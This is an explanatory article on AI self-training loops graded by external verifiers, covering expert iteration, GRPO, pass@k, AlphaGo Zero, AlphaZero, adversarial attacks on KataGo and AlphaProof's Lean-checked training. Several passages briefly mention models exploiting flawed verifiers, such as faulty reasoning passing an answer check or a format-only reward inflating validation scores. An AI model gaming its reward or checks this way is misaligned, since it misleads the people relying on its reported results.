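# Self-training loops in which an external verifier grades an AI model's outputs, and where they stall

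## How a model can train on its own checked outputs

In a self-training loop, an AI model produces outputs, an external verifier grades them, and the model trains on the graded outputs and starts again. The verifier may be a short program that compares answers with an answer key, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof), the rules of a board game, a suite of software tests or a second AI model. Researchers took up these loops largely because the older way of improving a language model on hard problems needs people to write solutions, and good ones are slow and expensive to get. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) starts from this shortage. A loop still needs tasks and a way to check solutions, but the model writes the solutions.

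A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It writes by drawing tokens from these probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The loop depends on this randomness. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that if a model always took the most probable token, its answers to a question would all be the same, and no verifier could pick out a better one.

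### One round of the loop

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks from a pool, for instance competition mathematics problems.
2. The model samples several outputs for each task.
3. The verifier grades every output, in the simplest case with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. An update rule changes the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its probabilities) so that outputs like the well-graded ones become more likely.
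5. The changed model goes back to the first step.

Singh and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 models using the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition math problems, as the pool. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, so one round produced 240,000 attempts, which a program could compare with the stored answers. Methods differ mainly in the fourth step, where expert iteration and GRPO are two common choices.

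### Expert iteration

Expert iteration keeps the accepted outputs, discards the rest and fine-tunes the model on what is left (to fine-tune is to train an existing model further on a chosen set of examples). Write x for a task, y for an output, θ for the model's parameters and r(x, y) for the verifier's grade, 1 or 0. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is

L(θ) = − average over sampled pairs of [ r(x, y) · log p(y | x; θ) ]

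Here log p(y | x; θ) is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to each successive token of y. A rejected output has r = 0, so it adds nothing to the loss. The loss is therefore the ordinary one for training on human solutions, applied to the model's own accepted outputs instead.

Singh and colleagues trace the scheme to 2017 work by Anthony and colleagues, in which a model learned to copy an "expert", a stronger player made by combining the model with tree search. Singh and colleagues replace the search with plain sampling and a filter. They keep at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems don't crowd out hard ones, and in every round they fine-tune the original base model instead of the previous round's model. On programming tasks, the two starting points did about equally well on the benchmark that supplied the training tasks, but starting from the base model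 transferred much better to a different benchmark.

Song and colleagues give a formula for the distribution over outputs that such a round aims at. It multiplies the model's old probability for each output by the verifier's grade, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and rescales the results to sum to one. With a flawless verifier and unlimited samples, one round of this is enough for the target distribution to solve every training task that the old model had any chance of solving. Tasks with no accepted output add nothing to the training. Because a high score on the training tasks is easy to reach, the only gain worth much is on tasks the model has not trained on.

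Singh and colleagues tested whether drawing more samples in a single round could replace repeated rounds. One round with three times as many solutions per problem brought a PaLM 2 model to 40.3% on the MATH test, against 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes a similar comparison. Fine-tuning on filtered samples from the starting model worked about as well at first as fine-tuning on samples from the current model, then fell clearly behind. The early similarity is to be expected, since the two models and their samples are nearly the same at that stage.

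### GRPO

Expert iteration learns nothing from failures beyond leaving them out. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, also pushes the model away from them. It is a reinforcement learning algorithm: it adjusts the model to earn more reward. When the reward comes from a checkable outcome such as a right answer or a valid proof, the field speaks of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the subject of a reference book by Kyars, *What is RLVR?*

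For each task the model samples a group of outputs, and the verifier gives output i the reward rᵢ. The advantage of that output, its standing relative to the rest of its group, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes every token of an output more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight outputs are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it does not need a second network.

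GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, so that a single batch cannot change that probability much, and it adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Clipping matters when the samples are stale, meaning that the model has been updated since it generated them. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with up to 32 updates on one batch of samples. Runs with clipping matched ordinary training, while those without it ended 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points lower.

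If all eight outputs are right, every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every difference from the mean is zero. The differences are also zero if all eight are wrong, because every reward is then 0. In both cases the standard deviation is zero too, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set the advantage to zero. The reward from this group therefore doesn't push the model in any direction, and the computation used to write and grade the eight outputs is wasted.

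When a group is nearly unanimous, its standard deviation is small, so dividing by it inflates the group's advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this bias, but it may not matter much in practice. Hou tried a variant that removed the division and also changed how the loss treats long outputs. It scored 0.3 and 1.8 points higher in two runs, about as much as the two runs differed from each other.

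### Eight samples per task

How often a group is unanimous depends on how hard the task currently is for the model. If the model succeeds with probability p on each try, eight independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)⁸ and all succeed with probability p⁸. Otherwise, the group is mixed.

| Success rate per try | All eight wrong | All eight right | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.92% | about 0 | 0.08% |
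| 2% | 85% | about 0 | 15% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 95% | about 0 | 66% | 34% |

At a 2% success rate, then, 15% of tasks yield any correct output, and at 0.01% fewer than one in a thousand do. The other tasks give expert iteration no outputs to keep and GRPO no differences in score to learn from. At 95%, every output is correct on about two tasks in three, and GRPO learns nothing from those either. Expert iteration keeps these outputs, but they are a representative sample of what the model already writes, so training on them changes little.

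Whether a task is too hard for a loop depends partly on the prompt. Hou's base model answered 0.08% of questions correctly when the prompt contained no worked examples, which puts it at the hard end of this table. At that rate, 99.4% of groups are all wrong, and a run of 6,400 groups would have produced about 40 that were useful for training. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, with the model's parameters unchanged, raised the rate to 18.3%, at which the formula gives 80% mixed groups.

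Real task pools produce fewer mixed groups than the formula predicts, because it assumes the same success rate for every task. A pool with an average success rate of 50% may consist largely of tasks the model always solves and tasks it never solves. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) measured the share of mixed groups over whole GRPO runs with groups of eight. It ranged from 37% for a small model on logic puzzles to 53% for a larger one on mathematics. The remaining groups, roughly half of the sampling, provided no signal from the reward.

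Larger groups help when the success rate is in the middle of the range. With 64 samples per task, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, 73% of groups are mixed (containing both successes and failures) at a 2% success rate, but only 0.6% are at 0.01%. *DAPO* (2025) discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This reached the same performance in fewer training steps, but the step count understates the sampling required because it leaves out the discarded samples. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of tries before a task has shown at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. This is 3 tries at a 50% success rate, 20 at 95%, 50 at 2% and 10,000 at 0.01%.

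The useful band also moves during training. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes how all-wrong groups are common early, while the model is weak, and all-right groups become more common later. Ellison and colleagues compare two hypothetical tasks. One rises from a 5% to a 20% success rate, and its chance of giving a mixed group of eight rises from 34% to 83%. The other rises from 55% to 92%, a larger gain in accuracy, but its chance of giving a mixed group falls from 99% to 49%. As the model masters tasks, they stop giving mixed groups, so a fixed pool will run out of useful tasks unless the model begins to solve some that were too hard.

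### Success in several tries: pass@k

Because a self-training loop can use even occasional successes as training data, a model's chance of success over several tries matters as well as its first-try success rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's programming model Codex on 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

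Drawing k outputs once and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k outputs that contain no correct one. The result is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. A tempting shortcut is to put the measured success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, but this comes out too low on average. With one correct output among ten, and k = 5, exactly half of the possible selections include the correct one, so the estimator gives 0.5. The shortcut gives 0.41.

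The gap between pass@1 and pass@k roughly measures how much room a loop has to improve the model, since it reflects correct outputs that the model can produce but usually does not. Singh and colleagues found that their loop raised pass@1 substantially, but they concede that it may not close the whole gap when k is large.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

Self-training on checked outputs is worthwhile only because grading an output can be easier than producing it. Sudoku is an example. The solver must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. That usually means trying a digit, following its consequences and backing out when they clash. Checking a filled grid takes 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box, plus a check that the printed clues are still in place. Song and colleagues note that solving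 Sudokus of arbitrary size is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every puzzle in a time that grows only as a polynomial of its size. Checking a solution does take only polynomial time, so a verifier with a few lines of code can grade answers that it couldn't produce.

For other tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Wei gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often means doing the addition again, and a claim that a new diet is healthy takes a moment to make but years to test. Trivia questions are a disputed example. Song and colleagues expected a model's own checking to add little there, reasoning that a model that doesn't know a fact can neither state it nor confirm it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that a model in training learns to recognise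 a fact before it can produce it, so checking is easier for at least a period.

How easy an output is to check also depends on what the verifier has been given. A verifier with an answer key can grade the 900-digit sum in seconds, and Wei observes that good test cases make it possible to grade a program without reading it. A single Sudoku checker works on any puzzle, but someone has to prepare answer keys and test cases for each task beforehand, so the supply of tasks depends on the supply of verifiers.

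Wei derives a "verifier's law" from examples like these: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it leaves out how often the model succeeds to begin with. A model that succeeds at a task 0.01% of the time will learn almost nothing from eight samples, even if a verifier can instantly and flawlessly mark each one right or wrong. A graded reward, which Wei lists among the things that make a task verifiable, would help because it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them, so eight wrong answers could get different scores. Wei acknowledges that most benchmarks have no such reward.

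### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if every output it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct output. The Sudoku checker is both. A test suite for a program is usually not sound, because a faulty program can pass every test in it. An answer key used with a crude text comparison is not complete, because it rejects "0.5" where the key has "1/2". It is also not sound if the goal is to teach reasoning, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Singh and colleagues got many more such solutions when they tried a technique that shows the model the correct answer and asks for a derivation.

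In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve "verifier" for graders that are guaranteed to be sound and call the others judges. Kyars counts learned graders as verifiers too. The wider sense is more useful for comparing loops, as long as one asks which errors each verifier makes and whether they are random or follow a pattern that the model can learn to exploit.

### Recognising a stall

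A loop has stalled when further rounds no longer raise performance on tasks outside the training set, or begin to lower it. A stall can't be detected from the training score alone. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the training score rose linearly with each round, but the score on the MATH test rose only a little after the first round, and the score on the programming test fell in the second. They suspect overfitting, in which a model becomes too closely fitted to its particular training problems. The programming set had only 2,342 problems.

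The test must also use a trustworthy grader, whatever the training reward was. Hou ran one experiment that rewarded an answer's format and ignored its content. The validation code at first reused this reward, so it reported an accuracy near 100% at each of 80 steps when it was measuring the share of answers that were well-formed.

In GRPO, an earlier warning sign is a rising share of unanimous groups, in which every output gets the same grade. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends recording this share from the first step, because a run whose groups are all unanimous has stopped learning, even if its other curves look healthy. Research cited in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) found that the resulting loss of usable advantages strongly predicts stagnation.

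A falling accuracy curve can still mislead. When Hou set the learning rate, the size of each update, three times too high, accuracy peaked at 48% on step 30 and dropped to 37% by step 80. The learning rate caused the drop, and nothing was wrong with the tasks or the verifier. Even at the chosen setting, one run peaked at step 150 of 200 and then lost 3.3 points, while another that differed only in its random seed was most accurate at the last step.

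Four questions therefore apply to any loop of this kind. Where do the tasks come from, and can they get harder as the model improves? What does the verifier wrongly accept or miss? How large was the gain over the base model on tasks it had not trained on? What stopped the improvement? The last question sometimes has no answer, because some runs, like Hou's second, use up their budget before any stall appears.

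## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, checked by the rules of the game

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go without training on any human games. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives two reasons for doing without such data: it is often expensive or unavailable, and it may limit the strength of a program that imitates it.

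AlphaGo Zero became the template for later self-training loops because it progressed from random play to playing far better than the best humans, using only an exact check on the results. AlphaProof, for instance, applies the same method to mathematical proofs, with a proof assistant as the verifier.

### How search supplies the training targets

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move, written p, and a value, written v. The value estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network's parameters start out random, so at first neither output is informative.

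1. At each move of a game against itself, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations and returns an improved set of move probabilities, π.
2. The program picks its move using π, and play continues until the game ends.
3. A scoring routine applies the rules of Go to the final board. Every position from the game gets a label z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
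4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
5. The updated network guides the searches in later games.

The search runs 1,600 simulations per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of play, choosing at every step the move a with the highest

Q(a) + k · P(a) · √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N(a))

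P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) counts the earlier simulations that took it, Q(a) is the average value of the positions they reached, and k is a constant. The score of an unvisited move depends on P(a), so the search begins with the moves the network favors. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and Q(a) matters more. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program averages that value into Q for every move along the path. Moves that keep leading to bad positions get few visits. The program computes the probabilities π from these visit counts.

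The network's loss is

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If v was 0.6 and the player lost, the term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, compared with 0.16 if the player won. The second term, summed over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent half its visits on that move, training pushes the network's probability towards 50%. The last term discourages large parameters to limit overfitting.

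Expert iteration with plain sampling can only select from outputs the model already produces. Search gives the network a better target than its own first choice at every position, including those in lost games. After training, Silver and colleagues measured an Elo rating of 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 for the same network with search. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games, so the network without search would almost never win. Search was therefore still producing much stronger moves than the network when training ended, although a network of fixed size may not be able to learn them all.

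### Exact grades and an equal opponent

The rules of Go give a verifier that is both sound and complete. Like the Sudoku checker, the scoring routine needs no answer key. The training data still contained a few wrong grades, because the program saved time by resigning games it estimated were lost. Silver and colleagues turned off resignation in 10% of games and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games were winnable.

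Self-play also supplies the curriculum, so the program does not depend on a fixed pool of tasks that it would outgrow. The program plays both sides, so every game has one winner and one loser at any skill level, and the success rate stays near 50%, in the middle of the useful range. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive.

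AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from human beginners. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training.

To keep the games varied, the program chose the first 30 moves of each game at random in proportion to their visits in the search, instead of always taking the most visited move. Random noise in the search also gave every legal move some chance of being tried. The opponent stayed strong because a new version of the network began generating games only if it beat the current best version in more than 55% of 400 test games.

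### Match results and a flattening curve

AlphaZero, the successor, dropped this test and updated a single network continually. It also no longer used the symmetry of the Go board to multiply the training data by eight, and it counted a draw as z = 0. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so it was the training method that generalised.

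| Program | Training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days, 4.9 million games | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
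| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on human-designed knowledge of their games. The training times look short because DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips to generate AlphaZero's games. Nine hours on that many chips equals about five years of computing on a single chip.

To isolate what self-play added to AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. This network predicted experts' moves more accurately than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

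AlphaGo Zero's progress slowed during its 40-day training run but did not stall. It passed AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, within three days, reached the level of AlphaGo Master, rated 4,858, around day 21, and finished at 5,185. It gained roughly 1,100 points in 18 days, then about 330 in the last 19. These ratings come from a tournament held after training, so they only approximate its progress during the run. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a loop in which each small improvement produces better games for the next round. In the second half of the run, those improvements averaged about 17 points a day.

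In chess, part of any flattening may come from the rating scale. Strong players draw most of their games, as the 839 draws with Stockfish illustrate, and Silver and colleagues note that this compresses differences in rating.

### Attacks on KataGo

Matches against strong conventional players reveal little about how a program handles an opponent unlike any of them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested KataGo against such opponents. KataGo is an open-source program that trains in the AlphaZero style, and it was then the strongest Go program available to the public. There was reason to expect it to hold up, because idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit, and ordinary self-play should at least expose easily found weaknesses.

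Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program using a method similar to AlphaZero's, but had it play every game against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The training therefore rewarded any way of beating this one opponent, whether or not it was good Go.

The first adversary used 0.13% as much computation for training as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It left stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, territory with enemy stones still in it did not count. With a hard-coded restriction on passing, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this adversary.

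Training an adversary against the patched program produced a more serious attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of example games, describes how the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then encircles the surrounding stones, which form a ring. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the adversary captures it. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

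This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits (simulations per move), where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, the attack still won 95.7% of games. Even at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it won 72% of 50 games. More search helped, but the search uses the same network to evaluate positions, so it probably repeats the network's mistake unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

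The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo by being better at Go. Its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. A Go expert on the research team studied the game records and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

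### Training against the attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. The same rules graded the games, and only the starting positions had changed. KataGo learned to refute the attack from correct grades once its training included the relevant positions, which is good evidence that the verifier had never been the problem.

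But the repair was narrow. When Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a variation on the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences and found new attacks that beat all of them. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on more of the hand-picked positions. They ran nine rounds of an arms race in which KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other. They also trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge large groups badly.

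| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine-round arms race | Arms race's last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine-round arms race | Newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine-round arms race | Newly trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
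| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The 65% in the first row falls to 27% when KataGo uses 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The newly trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits was almost useless at 4,096, but it had used less than 5% of the computation that went into the program it attacked. The "gift" attack needed about 6%. In that attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

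More recently, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat top Go programs with deliberately chaotic, weak-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. This is anecdotal and much weaker evidence than measured win rates, but it fits the earlier human wins at the same handicap. Beating KataGo with conventional play is far harder. South Korea's leading player, Shin Jin-seo, won a game against it by four and a half points in July 2026, but he started with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

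With convolutional networks largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. This could happen if the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe. The side that owns the ring won't defend it and the other side won't attack it, so the game ends without the capture that would have corrected the estimate. Although the rules grade every finished game correctly, the network gets no feedback on situations that neither side brings about.

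A wider range of positions may not be enough. In the arms race, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary, and every attack used some form of ring. Humans find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against the next. Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program, and they also suggest training against a varied population of opponents. Most of the computation would go into finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much in the arms race as training KataGo to resist them.

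## AlphaProof, checked by a proof assistant

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind program that searches for proofs of mathematical theorems and trains on the ones it finds. Its verifier is Lean, a proof assistant for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as computer code. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's mix of search and self-training to theorem proving. A proof can be checked exactly, like the result of a finished game of Go, but a prover has no opponent to keep supplying it with tasks of the right difficulty. DeepMind spent more computing time producing problems than on the main phase of learning to solve them.

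### Lean and its kernel

Lean separates a theorem's statement from its proof. For example, a statement might be that for natural numbers a and b, if b = 0, then a − b = a. Users normally build the proof with tactics, commands that each carry out one step, such as rewriting an expression or splitting a problem into cases. After every tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the facts available and the goals still to prove. In this example, one tactic can replace b with 0, which turns the goal into a − 0 = a, and a simplification tactic then proves it. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

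Tactics can be large, complicated programs, but nobody has to trust them. They build a formal object called a proof term, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that this term proves the statement. Proofs can also draw on Mathlib, a shared library that contains more than 255,000 proofs, according to *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026).

The kernel is meant to be a sound verifier, but it cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended.

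### Searching for a proof

A tactic is a piece of text, so the choice of tactics is practically unlimited, whereas a Go player chooses among at most a few hundred moves. AlphaProof's network, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, reads the proof state and proposes six tactics at a time. It also outputs a value, an estimate of how much work remains. Lean runs each proposed tactic immediately, and the search drops those that fail. The search gets more tactics from the network at states it visits often.

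Every tactic earns a reward of −1, so a proof that needs seven more tactics in a row has a return of −7, and shorter proofs score higher.

The scoring gets less obvious when a tactic splits one goal into several. Kripner and Straka give the example of proving that n · m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. Each number is either zero or the successor of another number, so splitting on both produces four goals, and the proof needs all four. The search tree therefore has OR nodes, where the program chooses among tactics and needs only one that works, and AND nodes, where it has to prove every subgoal.

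AlphaProof gives an AND node the return of its hardest subgoal, the one with the longest remaining proof, instead of the sum of its subgoals' returns. Suppose one split of a goal leaves two subgoals that take five tactics each, and another leaves subgoals that take two and eight. A sum would score both splits at −10. AlphaProof's rule scores them at −5 and −8, so the program learns to prefer splits into subgoals of similar difficulty, which is the reason Hubert and colleagues give for the rule.

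To compare options, the search converts an estimate of T remaining tactics into the score 0.99^(T − 1), which is 1 for one tactic, 0.91 for ten and 0.61 for fifty. At an OR node, it favors options with high scores and adds a bonus for less explored ones, much as AlphaZero does. At an AND node, it uses one minus the score, so it favors the unproven subgoal that looks hardest. This makes sense because work on the easy subgoals is wasted if the hardest one turns out to be impossible.

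AlphaProof never has to commit to a step because it has no opponent. It keeps a single search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any part of it until it finds a proof or runs out of its search budget.

### A start from human proofs

A prover can't start with random moves as AlphaGo Zero did, because random text is almost never a valid tactic and the prover would have practically no successes to learn from. DeepMind first pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, for roughly 50 passes. It then fine-tuned the network on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib's human-written proofs. DeepMind also used these proofs to set the first targets for the value output, since the number of steps left in a finished proof is easy to count.

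### Eighty million formal problems

In Go, self-play can reach every position from the empty board, but mathematics has no starting position that leads to every problem worth practising on. Somebody has to supply the problems, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore used a language model to translate problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, a process called automatic formalization.

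The translator was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for around 50 of them. To get more training examples, the developers had the model translate problems that already had an expert version, and AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent, with Lean checking the proofs. Translations proved equivalent were added to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples, so the translator had its own self-training loop.

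The AlphaProof project turned about 1 million informal problems into about 80 million formal ones, partly by producing many translations of each. This took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's specialised AI chips).

Many translations were wrong. A panel of Lean experts judged that, just before the 2024 Olympiad, the system translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems correctly on its first try. The rate was 81% in algebra, 77% in number theory and only 33% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. On 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the rate was 64%.

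Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives an example of such a mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a hasty translation might state that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

A mistranslation that makes a statement false hardly matters for training, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and the kernel can grade a disproof like any other proof. But disproving a faulty version of Fermat's theorem is useless to someone who wants to know about the theorem itself. A mistranslation can also make a hard problem trivial to prove. In miniF2F, a standard set of school-competition problems, Hubert and colleagues found statements with contradictory hypotheses, from which anything can be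 proved. They corrected the set before testing AlphaProof on it.

It is less certain how much AlphaProof learns from the faulty problems. Hubert and colleagues say that it often resolved them quickly, which suggests that many were too easy for it to learn much from them.

### Proving and disproving at scale

In the main training phase, a scheduling program called the matchmaker assigns problems to many copies of the prover, with half the attempts going to proving and half to disproving. It gives full weight to new problems and to those the prover solves only some of the time. In the settings Hubert and colleagues list, a problem still unsolved after eight attempts drops to a tenth of that weight, one proved twelve times in a row to a thousandth, and a disproved one to zero. This weighting focuses the prover on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard to be useful. A problem's search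 budget starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% with each recent failure, up to 16,000.

Only successful attempts feed back into the network, which learns to predict the tactics in verified proofs and disproofs and the number of steps left at each point. This is expert iteration in its original sense, with tree search as the expert. A tenth of the training data still comes from Mathlib.

The phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. The share of problems that AlphaProof had proved or disproved rose steadily, until only a fraction remained undecided. AlphaProof also got better at problems outside the training set. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

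Hubert and colleagues report no stall on these outside problems, but the shrinking share of undecided problems means the loop was using up its pool.

### Longer search and training on variants

AlphaProof can use more computation on a problem it can't solve in two ways. It can search for longer, or it can train further with that problem as the target, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. For the second method, Gemini writes variants of the target problem to give AlphaProof tasks of varying difficulty, which one hard problem can't provide. These include special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous problems. Gemini then writes more variants based on the promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof runs its usual training loop on the target and its variants, starting from the network that the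 main training phase produced.

| Average computing time per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past Olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Olympiad set has 258 problems and leaves out geometry. The Putnam column covers 189 problems that DeepMind kept out of training. The best rival system in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 5.3% of them. DeepMind also removed Lean code from the pretraining text and filtered the training pool for near-copies of test problems, though the pretraining text may have included informal solutions to some old test problems.

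Training on variants added about 15 percentage points to the Olympiad score, but it used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, had already added 10.5 points. If search had continued to improve at that rate, a further thousandfold increase would have added about 12. The gains from search may well level off before then, so the advantage of training could be larger than these figures suggest. But the figures don't separate the effect of training from that of the extra computation. At the full budget, the 258 Olympiad problems took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the whole main training phase.

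Even with the full budget, AlphaProof solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra. The translator was also worst at combinatorics, so the training pool probably contained fewer faithfully translated problems of that kind. Combinatorics may also be harder for a prover that works in Lean.

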